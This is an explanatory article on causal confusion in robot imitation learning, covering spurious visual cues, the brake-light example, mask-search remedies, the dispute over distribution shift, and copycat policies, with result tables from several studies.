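# Causal confusion and misleading visual cues: why learned robot policies grasp the wrong object

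## Learning from demonstrations and the meaning of causal confusion

Causal confusion is a fault in robots that learn by imitation. A person shows the robot how to do a task, usually by steering its arm through the movements, and a program learns from the recordings which movement goes with which situation. The recordings also include things the person wasn't attending to, such as the other items on the counter, the camera angle and the pose of the robot's arm. If one of these always accompanies the right movement, the program may learn to rely on it, and the mistake goes unnoticed as long as the two occur together. When they no longer do, the robot may grasp the wrong item smoothly and competently, or close its gripper where the right one used to be.

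### How a robot learns from recordings

A *policy* is the learned function from what a robot senses to its next movement. The simplest way to learn one is *behavioural cloning*. At each moment of a demonstration, the robot records an observation (camera images and sensor readings) and the demonstrator's action. Training then adjusts the policy to predict each recorded action from its observation. A *loss* measures the prediction error, for example as the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements, or as the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrated action. The aim is to find the policy π that minimises the average of loss(π(*o*), *a*) over all recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*.

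To check the trained policy, engineers hold out some demonstrations and measure the loss on them. A low held-out loss shows that the policy has not simply memorised its training pairs. But the held-out demonstrations usually come from the same person at the same table in front of the same camera, so they contain the same regularities as the training pairs.

A deployed policy meets situations that its training data lack, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. Part of the shift comes from the policy itself. The demonstrator's skill determines what the cameras see next during a demonstration, but once the policy controls the arm, its own small errors do. If the arm drifts two centimetres off course, the cameras record a view that no demonstrator produced. The rest of the shift comes from changes in the world, such as someone moving the bowl or bumping the camera. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine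 (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain why distribution shift matters more for robots than for ordinary prediction problems. When test data come from the same source as training data, a misleading regularity still holds and does little harm. But a robot's actions change what it sees next, so the regularity can fail as soon as the robot starts to move.

### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

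Much of the recent evidence concerns *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model, a neural network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Further training on robot data turns it into a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions.

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned robot policy of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The model receives two or three camera images, a command in words and the angles of the robot's joints. The joint angles are a form of *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joints, hand position and gripper. The model outputs an *action chunk*, a series of future actions predicted together. Each chunk holds 50 actions, or one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 actions per second. To produce a chunk, the model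 starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps. It has 3.3 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion come from PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model, and 300 million are in a new component that handles the actions.

VLAs still learn by imitation. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives their usual training objective as maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrated action chunk, given the images, the joint state and the instruction. A pretrained model may already represent what a cup looks like, but it still has to learn from demonstrations how the image of the cup should affect the arm's movement. Linking a word in the instruction to the right object in the current image is called *grounding*, and the objective does not require it if the policy has an easier way to predict the demonstrated action.

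Four models recur in the experiments: π0, its successor π0.5, OpenVLA and SmolVLA. The training data for π0.5 includes about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes, and its developers tested it in homes absent from that data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present a later model from the same company in *π0.7*. OpenVLA is an open model whose developers fine-tuned (further trained) a vision-language model called Prismatic on open robot datasets alone. SmolVLA, which Hugging Face released in 2025, is a much smaller open model for modest hardware. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, note that VLAs need fine-tuning on demonstrations from the particular setting before practical use. A narrow set of such demonstrations, all from one table, can easily contain accidental regularities that go unnoticed.

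Many of the tests run on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, and they supplied 50 human demonstrations for every task. The simulator decides success by checking conditions such as whether the bowl is on the plate. The tasks come in four suites:

| Suite | Tasks | What changes from task to task |
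|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Which of two identical bowls to move; only their places tell them apart |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | The object to pick up and put down |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | The goal; the objects and their arrangement stay the same |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | A mixture; 90 short tasks and 10 long ones, the latter known as LIBERO-Long |

Holding most things constant lets an experimenter isolate one kind of knowledge, but it also lets a policy use the constant things as cues. In LIBERO-Goal, a policy could in principle learn a fixed movement for each instruction and never locate anything. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in their own experiments, where giving the policy an encoding of the full task description worked no better than encoding the task number alone. The words were no more useful than a label in that setting, though the networks were much smaller than today's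 VLAs.

### What a failed trial can mean

A success rate is the share of trials in which the goal condition held at the end. In a failed trial, the robot may have reached for the wrong object, reached for the right one but missed the grasp, or hit something on the way. These errors have different causes, and only some are relevant to causal confusion.

Two failed trials with *FIT-MAC* (2026), a system in which a vision-language model selects the target and a controller then moves the arm, show the difference between choosing the wrong object and failing to grasp the right one. In the first trial, the instruction asked for the bowl next to the cookie box, but the model selected the bowl next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped it. In the second, the model selected the correct bowl and the gripper reached it, but repeatedly failed to grasp it until the trial stalled. A success rate counts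 both trials as failures, although a better gripper could have prevented only the second failure.

Missed grasps tend to have mundane causes. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes them to misalignments of less than a centimetre or errors in wrist roll, typically on small features such as a zipper tab. It classifies choosing the wrong object separately, as a failure to follow the instruction. In the real-robot trials reported in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025), bad grasps of correctly identified objects were more common than identification errors. The object sometimes slipped out of the gripper, or the gripper hit it on the approach.

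Fang and colleagues measured the difference in 50 simulated tasks, recording whether the gripper came within a small radius of the correct object, whether it grasped that object, and whether the whole task succeeded. A fine-tuned π0 averaged 84.5%, 54.4% and 30.4% on these measures. Its success rate was similar when the destination was an unfamiliar item, such as a keyboard in place of a plate (24.4%), and when the instruction contained a distracting negation (22.2%). But the gripper approached the correct object in every trial with the unfamiliar destination, compared with only 71.9% of trials with the negation.

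Even these finer measures need some care, because a gripper that passes close to the cup on its way to the bowl would count as having approached the cup. In two case studies, Fang and colleagues also recorded "wrong object attempts", which they define as any movement of an object other than the one to be picked up, so an accidental nudge counts the same as a deliberate grasp. Under the labelling instructions in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), contact between the gripper and an object other than the target counts as going for the wrong object, even without a good grasp, while clutter and the absence of any attempt have their own labels. Rates of wrong-object grasps from different tests are therefore not directly comparable.

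Collisions are the easiest failure to overlook, because a run can include one and still count as a success. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of a contest-winning policy performing simulated household tasks. The experts' findings fell into ten types of failure. Failed grasps occurred in the most tasks, collisions were also common, and confusing one object with another was a separate category. The contest's score is based only on the final state of the target objects. In one example, the robot put three appliances in a cabinet, but it dropped a mixer along the way and left the cabinet open. This run scores 0.75 under the contest's rules, for three of four sub-goals, and 0.50 under Rasouli and colleagues' stricter rules, which give no credit for the dropped mixer.

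### Causal confusion, with a cup and a bowl

A *spurious cue* is a feature that accompanies the demonstrated action in the training data but does not cause it. *Causal confusion* is a policy's reliance on such a cue instead of the actual cause of the demonstrator's action, and the rule the policy learns from the cue is a *shortcut*. De Haan and colleagues named the problem in robot imitation and gave it a formal causal model. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey, *Causal Machine Learning*, that the imitator can observe every input the expert observed but lacks information about which ones caused the expert's action. An extra sensor does not supply that information and may add another spurious cue.

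An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. The objects come from Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, who use a cup beside a bowl to motivate a training method in which the teacher marks what matters. Suppose a person demonstrates picking up a cup, and in every demonstration the cup stands exactly 10 cm to the left of a bowl. Measure positions in centimetres from the left end of the counter, and let the policy predict the grasp point as

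grasp point = *w*₁ × (cup position) + *w*₂ × (bowl position − 10).

In every demonstration the bowl's position minus 10 is the cup's position. The formula therefore reduces to (*w*₁ + *w*₂) × (cup position), and it gives the right answer whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy that. Here are three of them, first on a training demonstration, then on a held-out one, then after someone has moved the bowl 20 cm further to the right and left the cup alone:

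| Weights (cup, bowl) | Training: cup at 40, bowl at 50 | Held out: cup at 25, bowl at 35 | Bowl moved: cup at 40, bowl at 70 | Final distance from the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 0 cm |
| ½, ½ | 40 | 25 | 50 | 10 cm |
| 0, 1 | 40 | 25 | 60 | 20 cm |

All three policies have zero error in the held-out column, so an engineer who picks the policy with the lowest held-out error has no grounds for picking the one that relies on the cup. A thousand more demonstrations would not help if the bowl stood 10 cm from the cup in every one. Dai and colleagues prove in general that, for linear policies whose inputs are correlated in this way, infinitely many weightings reproduce the demonstrations and give different actions only when the correlation changes.

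The policy that training produces depends on details unrelated to the task, such as the weights' starting values. The standard procedure starts both weights at zero and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss. Because the two inputs have identical values in every demonstration, both weights receive identical adjustments and finish at one half each. The resulting policy misses the cup by 10 cm after the bowl moves, even though the training went as intended.

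In this simplified example, one demonstration with a different gap would rule out every policy that uses the bowl. If the bowl is 25 cm from the cup, the prediction is off by 15 × *w*₂ cm, which is zero only when *w*₂ is zero. Real recordings give less clear evidence. If the gap varies between 9 and 11 cm, a policy that relies entirely on the bowl is never off by more than 1 cm. An error that small adds little to the loss, and a wide gripper may still grasp the cup. A camera image also contains far more than two numbers, so many other things in the scene could mislead a policy in the same way as the bowl.

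The illustration also shows why the label on a failed trial does not reveal its cause. With all the weight on the bowl, the gripper closes on bare counter at 60 cm, and an observer would probably record a missed grasp. If a sugar jar were there, the same shortcut would lead the policy to pick up the jar. A robot can also take the wrong object without causal confusion. The wrong bowl in *FIT-MAC* may only reflect a vision-language model that misread "next to the cookie box". To show that a policy relies on a spurious cue, an experimenter has to move the cue, keep the true cause in place, and see whether the arm follows the cue.

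## The brake-light example and the first experiments on causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues introduced causal confusion with a hypothetical example of two driving policies, both trained by behavioural cloning on the same recordings of a human driver. Policy A receives a camera image of the windshield and the dashboard, while policy B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. An indicator light on the dashboard comes on when the driver presses the brake. Both policies predict the recorded braking well, but on the road only B brakes for pedestrians. Policy A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. Policy A performs worse than B despite having more information, which de Haan and colleagues regard as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

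An invented example shows how good such a rule can look. A recording of a drive with ten stops has 1,000 frames. The driver brakes in every frame with a pedestrian in the road and in no others, and the brake light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier.

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the road (driver brakes) | 490 | 10 |
| Road clear (driver does not brake) | 10 | 490 |

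The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver's action in 980 of the 1,000 recorded frames, or 98%. Its 20 errors fall on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, the only frames where the driver's action changed. A car that follows this rule starts with the light off, and because the light comes on only when the car brakes, the car never brakes.

### Seeing the light on and switching it on

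The formal version of the argument uses a *functional causal model*, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise. At each moment, the observation X consists of n variables, some of which affect the expert's action A. The others are nuisance variables. The previous observation and action, together called Z, affect all the current variables. Z is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together even if neither affects the other. For example, a pedestrian who stepped into the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which switched the brake light on. The same pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking while the light is on.

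Two probabilities describe the link between the light and braking. The conditional probability p(A | X) is how often the driver brakes in recorded moments when the light is on, which is 98% in the table above. The interventional probability p(A | do(X)) is how often the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on, regardless of what had happened before. In the model, do(X) replaces the equation that normally determines X with a chosen value, which cuts the link from Z. Switching the light on in this way does not affect the driver's braking.

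Behavioural cloning fits the first probability. Once the policy is driving, its own actions affect Z, and the light and the pedestrian are no longer correlated as they were in the recordings. De Haan and colleagues model any such shift as an intervention on X, so a policy robust to it must match p(A | do(X)). They also prove that a policy that matches the expert under every intervention must depend on the same variables as the expert. The proof assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that every causal link leaves a statistical trace in the data.

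### Adding the previous action to the input

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added an equivalent of the brake light to standard control tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrations came from expert policies that had learned the tasks by trial and error. In the "confounded" version of each task, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a digit in the corner of the screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the Atari screen had no added digit.

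All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With the original input, their reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the previous action added, they needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy had the *lower* held-out loss of the two and still scored worse when it played. (Policies that fall back on their previous action are now known as copycats.)

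For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reproduced results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Its policies learned from 2.5 million frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. They then drove in eight places that were not in the training data, and the game took over whenever a car got stuck. Two of the policies differed only in whether they received the car's recent path.

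| | Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | Distance driven between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here measures how little probability a policy gives to the expert's actions. With history as an input, the policy predicted those actions better, but the car covered about half the distance between interventions and collided almost twice as often. This happened even though Wang and colleagues had perturbed the expert's driving every 30 seconds so that the data would include recoveries from errors. De Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. Better prediction with worse driving is certainly a symptom of causal confusion, but the experiment did not change the history while keeping the road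 the same, so we can only infer that the policy relied on its past path. The collision figures also vary a great deal.

Statistics on the recordings would not have identified the misleading input. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, and the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A standard method of causal discovery would check which variables still carry information about the current action once Z is known. All three then fell below 0.03 bits because the car's current state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so the test would have rejected the real causes along with the previous action.

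### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues therefore propose a remedy that collects new evidence after training a network with randomly hidden inputs. Each training example comes with a random *mask*, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per input variable. The network receives the mask and the variables multiplied by it, so a zero hides a variable. It learns to predict the expert's action from the variables that remain. MountainCar has three inputs (two describing the car's state, plus the previous action), so there are eight possible masks. After training, the single network contains eight policies, and changing the mask switches between them.

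The second stage can search for the best mask in two ways. With trial runs, the program draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy on the task, and records the total reward. A linear regression over the runs so far estimates how much each variable adds to the reward, and the next draw favours variables with high estimates. With expert queries, the program runs the policies and finds the situations where their actions differ most. It asks the expert what to do in those situations and keeps the mask whose policy best matches the answers. In the car example, a single answer from the driver about a clear road with the brake light on would distinguish the policy that uses the light from the one that responds to pedestrians.

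The natural comparison is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a widely used answer to distribution shift. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell presented it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), where they used it to train policies to steer in a kart-racing game and to play Super Mario Bros. DAgger first trains a policy on demonstrations and lets it act. An expert then labels the situations the policy got into with the correct actions. DAgger adds these to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this teaches the policy how to recover from its own mistakes. The drawback is that the expert has to keep labeling new situations.

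On MountainCar and Hopper, the trial-run search nearly matched the reward of the original, unconfounded policies after tens of runs, and it found the correct variables in both tasks. The expert-query search recovered only part of the lost reward, but it earned more than DAgger for the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, trial runs restored the policy's performance to its level without the digit on the screen, and in Enduro they helped considerably. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert predicts the score poorly.

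Random masking alone did clearly worse than the search. De Haan and colleagues tested this by running the network with every input visible, which amounts to ordinary *dropout* (hiding random inputs during training). *GABRIL* (2025) describes a later method, OREO, as hiding whole objects at random.

The search has several limits. With n variables there are 2ⁿ masks, which means 16,384 for Hopper's 14 variables and about a billion for the 30 that describe a Pong screen. The regression avoids trying them all by assuming that each variable contributes separately to the reward, so it could misestimate the value of two variables that are useful only together. The search also needs separate variables, because no mask can keep the pedestrian and hide the brake light if one number mixes the two. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs into mixtures, the final reward fell from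 −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari games, they had to train another network to compress each screen into roughly separate variables. They validated the remedy only on toy tasks with a nuisance variable they had added themselves.

### Random starting states and a two-armed robot

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later relaxed some of these requirements with a method that needs neither expert queries nor rewards. It relies on the experimenter usually being able to choose how a task begins. If the experimenter sets the starting state at random, no earlier event can link it to a nuisance variable such as the brake light. For each observed variable, the method then uses statistical tests across many demonstrations to check whether the variable depends on some part of the starting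 state, and whether that same part is related to the expert's first few actions. A variable is a possible cause only if some part of the starting state passes both tests, and the method masks all other variables.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given enough demonstrations, the method does not mask a real cause. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert uses only information from the true state of the system. They tested the method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. A coloured square or a moving dot in the corner of the image revealed the previous action. On the pole task, the masked policy did nearly as well as a policy for which a person had covered the square by hand. On the arm task, a gap remained, probably because the image compression had not fully separated the dot from everything else.

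The method is less useful for a cue like the bowl beside the cup. Random starts would place the cup and the bowl independently, and demonstrations from those starts already rule out the shortcut. The brake light is harder to handle because random starts break its link to braking only at the first step.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the random masks and the trial-run search to a simulated two-armed robot. One arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table. The experimenters then tested the robot with and without these extra cubes. An ordinary policy succeeded in 89% of trials with them and 23% without them. With the mask search, the success rates were 96% and 82%. A policy with a randomly chosen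 mask succeeded in 48% of trials without the extra cubes, so much of the gain came from the search.

Chen and colleagues dispute the need for separated variables. They prove that a learner can recover how the true causes determine the action even when the input variables are linked, including in circles. But the proof covers variables that influence one another, not a single number that mixes a cause with a nuisance. Their network also makes the 2ⁿ problem far worse, because it describes each image with 153,600 numbers. The search could try only a tiny fraction of the masks, and a mask that works well may not identify the causes correctly.

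It is also doubtful that causal confusion explains the ordinary policy's failure. The six cubes never moved during training, so their positions could not have predicted where the arm should go. In trials without the six cubes, the arm still touched the red cube 87% of the time, and most of the drop in success came later, in lifting it and handing it over. Chen and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations with more varied cubes. Success without the cubes rose only to 34% when the demonstrations always included six, in varying places and colours, but it rose to 91% when the number varied evenly from one to six. The policy may have done badly because the test images looked unlike its training data, which is distribution shift without any misleading correlation.

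### The argument that it is only distribution shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, found no true confounder in the original experiments. Confounding, in the strict sense, means that p(A | do(X)) differs from p(A | X), and they point out that the supposed confounder, the previous state and action, is fully observed. With unlimited demonstrations covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, behavioural cloning would recover that policy. On their account, the failure comes from too little data or an inadequate model, and feedback makes it worse. The learner's remaining errors concentrate on features, such as the previous action, that predict the expert well but are then corrupted by the policy's own mistakes.

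The brake-light table shows both halves of this argument. The pedestrian rule makes no errors and the light rule makes 20, so a good enough learner with enough data would choose the pedestrian rule. Suppose, however, that the camera is wrong about whether a pedestrian is present in 5% of frames, both when there is one and when there isn't. Among the frames where the light is on and the road looks clear, the driver is braking in about 25 and not braking in about 10, so the best prediction is still to brake. When the light is off and a pedestrian appears to be present, the best prediction is not to brake. The most accurate rule is now to follow the light every time, and more recordings of the same kind would not change that.

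Feedback determines how much harm such errors do. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, its total number of mistakes can grow with T²ε in the worst case, because one error can lead to unfamiliar situations and further errors. DAgger's worst case grows with Tε. For a 100-step task with 1% error, the bound for cloning is 100 mistakes, one at every step, while DAgger's is about one, multiplied by a factor for how hard mistakes are to undo. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert exactly, and cloning works given enough data. In the hard regime, it cannot, and the expert never visits some of the situations the policy will reach, so someone has to keep asking the expert what to do. In the intermediate "Goldilocks" regime, the policy is imperfect but the demonstrations include every situation at least occasionally.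 Their method for this regime runs the policy in a simulator and gives more weight to the demonstrations that resemble what it encounters.

They also repeated the basic experiment with 25 demonstrations and more thorough training:

| Average reward | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
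| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |

On MountainCar, the previous action did no harm, which supports their view that the earlier failure came from the data and training. The results for the simulated walking robots are less clear. Walker2d lost about 17% of its reward and Ant about 13%, but both varied widely between runs, and the comparison leaves out Hopper. One of de Haan and colleagues' own results also supports Spencer's view. They tried GAIL, a method that lets the policy practise until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. GAIL did equally well with and without the previous action despite doing no causal analysis, though it took about 1,500 runs on Hopper.

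Switching the light on over a clear road would show whether the policy relies on it, but this wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect the car to brake. A better test would keep the inputs the same, add demonstrations in which the light and the pedestrian appear separately, and train a more capable network. If the policy stops relying on the light, Spencer and colleagues are right about that case. If the reliance persists however much varied data the policy is trained on, the policy probably lacks something that the expert could see. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

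Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied that hidden-information case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). Two of them also worked on the Spencer paper, and they too class the de Haan experiments as distribution shift. In their simplest task, the expert knows which of five levers is correct, and the learner gets only noisy feedback after each pull. At some noise levels, a cloned policy picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, and was right only one time in five even after 2,000 pulls. It treated its own first pull as though the expert had made it, and therefore as evidence that the lever was correct. A learner that trained on its own behaviour treated its past pulls as interventions, which reveal nothing about what the expert knew, and it found the right lever whenever the feedback carried any information. If the expert used a hidden context, the recordings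 alone may not determine the right policy. Several policies can fit the demonstrations equally well, and *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the learner cannot rule any of them out.

Neither account quite fits the bowl that always stands 10 cm from the cup. Nothing is hidden from the policy, and the arm's errors as it reaches do not move the bowl, so there is no feedback loop like the one with the brake light. But the demonstrations never show the two objects any other distance apart, so the guarantee that cloning works with enough data does not apply, and reweighting the existing demonstrations cannot help.

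## Policies that repeat the previous action

De Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's input, but a policy can learn to copy that action even without this addition. In a hypothetical 100-step recording of a grasp, the gripper command is "open" for the first 60 steps and "close" for the last 40. Repeating the previous command gives the right answer at 98 of the 99 steps that have a previous command.

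| Steps | Demonstrator's command | Rule applied to the recording | Rule controlling the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–60 | open | open (right) | open |
| 61 | close | open (wrong) | open |
| 62–100 | close | close (right) | open |

In the recording, the rule is right again from step 62 because it copies the demonstrator's previous command, "close". When the rule controls the robot, it copies the robot's own previous command, so the gripper never closes, just as the car with the brake-light rule never brakes.

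### When copying pays off

Engineers often give a policy a few earlier observations along with the current one, because a single camera image doesn't show how fast anything is moving or what the arm is hiding. But two successive frames also show what the robot has just done, and the policy can learn to repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observation history makes past actions easy to recover.

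Their experiments used six simulated robots. The experts knew each robot's full state, but the clones received only the joint positions at the current and the preceding moment, so they had to infer speeds from the difference. To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, with no observations at all. They did this separately for the expert's movements and for the clone's. The clone's actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. The table gives four of them, with the clone's reward as a share of the expert's:

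| Task | Prediction error, expert | Prediction error, clone | Expert's error ÷ clone's | Clone's share of expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9.81 × 10⁻² | 2.97 × 10⁻² | 3.3 | 61% |
| Walker2d | 2.47 × 10⁻² | 0.46 × 10⁻² | 5.4 | 24% |
| Hopper | 8.60 × 10⁻³ | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 8.0 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 6.93 × 10⁻¹ | 0.18 × 10⁻¹ | 38.5 | 11% |

Wen and colleagues found that the more predictable a clone was compared with its expert, the less reward it earned, a trend that held across all six tasks. Individual failures were consistent with this. One Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. However, six tasks are few, and the causation could partly run the other way, since getting stuck also makes a robot's movements very predictable.

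### Hiding the previous action from the policy

Wen and colleagues' remedy splits the policy into two networks. An encoder compresses the observations into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder turns the embedding into the next action. A third network, the *adversary*, learns to predict the previous action from the embedding, while training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction as inaccurate as possible.

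In this simple form, the method removes too much information. The previous and next actions are usually almost the same, so an embedding with no information about the previous action contains little about the next one. Wen and colleagues therefore use a *target-conditioned* adversary, which also receives the correct next action as input. In the grasp example, if the next command is "close", the adversary can predict that the last one was "close" too, and it will be right at every such step except step 61. Removing the next command from the embedding would not make these predictions worse, so training does not push the encoder to remove it. The encoder only has to remove information about whether the gripper is switching at this step, which an embedding that stored the last command would reveal. Formally, the encoder maximises H(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *e*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the uncertainty about the previous action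 that remains given the embedding *e*ₜ and the next action *a*ₜ.

On Hopper, this worked as intended. A network could predict the previous action from the ordinary clone's embedding and the next action with an error of 0.38 × 10⁻³. The error rose to 5.97 × 10⁻³ with the adversary, close to the 5.00 × 10⁻³ error from using the next action alone. The new policy was ten times worse than the ordinary clone at predicting the expert's next action on held-out data, but it earned more than twice the reward.

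The full method adds an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on how much information the embedding carries. With both parts, the policy earned 94% of the expert's reward on HalfCheetah, 61% on Hopper and 53% on Walker2d. But the bottleneck alone did just as well on HalfCheetah, so the adversary contributed little there. On Humanoid, the policy's share of the expert's reward rose only from 11% to 14% even though the robot's actions became much less predictable, so copying probably explains only part of the gap. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method did not significantly improve performance when the observations were camera images.

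*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents one of two later methods designed for images. When the expert's action rarely changes, copying the previous action can have a lower loss than the best available policy that responds to the scene, much as the brake-light rule did with an unreliable camera. The method therefore trains a copycat first, finds the frames where it predicts badly, and gives those frames more weight when training the real policy. In the grasp example, counting step 61 ten times would raise the copycat's error from about 1% to about 9% (10 in 108).

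They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in heavy traffic:

| Share of drives completed | Current image only | With history | With history and extra weight on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed included in the input | 42.7% | 33.0% | 43.4% |
| Car's speed withheld | 9.2% | 25.7% | 36.8% |

Access to earlier frames made the policy worse when it already knew the car's speed, and better when those frames were its only source of that information. Giving extra weight to important changes improved the policy that used earlier frames in both cases. This weighting could backfire on recordings with mistakes, because a demonstrator's random slip also looks like an important change.

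In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained one part of their network to predict, from earlier frames, only the change from the previous action to the next. For most of a drive this change is close to zero, so knowing the previous action does little to help predict it. A second part combines the resulting features with the current image to choose the action. In heavy traffic, with speed withheld, this policy completed 52 of 100 drives on average, compared with 42 for keyframe weighting and 34 for ordinary cloning with history.

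Chuang and colleagues also tested the reliance on history directly by replacing all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that a moving car seemed to have been standing still. The ordinary policy switched from driving to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 22.96% for keyframe weighting and 16.18% for the new method. Because the current image stayed the same, this is stronger evidence of copying than a comparison between policies with and without history. On the simulated roads, copying made some cars stop for a pedestrian and never set off again, and others drive on when they should have braked.

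### Diffusion policies and the opposite error

Many robot arms now run *diffusion policies*, which refine random numbers into a chunk of actions, much as π0 does. A regression policy computes a single best guess instead. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether both kinds copy. Their measure, the *action predictability ratio*, is

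ratio = (error in predicting the expert's actions from past actions) ÷ (the same error for the policy's actions).

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions follow from its past actions more closely than the expert's do, as a copycat's do. The fourth column of the table for the simulated robots gives this ratio, and Wen and colleagues used its logarithm.

On three simulated manipulation tasks, regression policies scored above 1, while diffusion policies scored far below 1. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. This matters when a task allows several strategies. If half the demonstrators go around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that chooses a side again with each action chunk may start left and then swerve right.

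However, the ratio only describes how the robot moved, not what the network relied on. In two of the three tasks, the diffusion policies with history never succeeded, and a robot that has gone off course can also move unpredictably.

Torne and colleagues' remedy, *past-token prediction*, is nearly the opposite of the adversarial approach. From a history of 16 frames, the policy has to output both the actions it took during those frames and the ones to take next, so it must retain information about the past. To save memory, they first train the image encoder on short histories, then freeze it and train only the part that produces actions. While the robot is running, the policy generates several candidate sequences, and the robot follows the one whose past actions best match what it did. Raising the number of candidates from one to five improved success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

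In six simulated tasks, the success rates (in %) were:

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and past-token prediction | Regression, no history | Regression, history | Regression, history and past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
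| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
| Long-horizon square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 17 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 68 |

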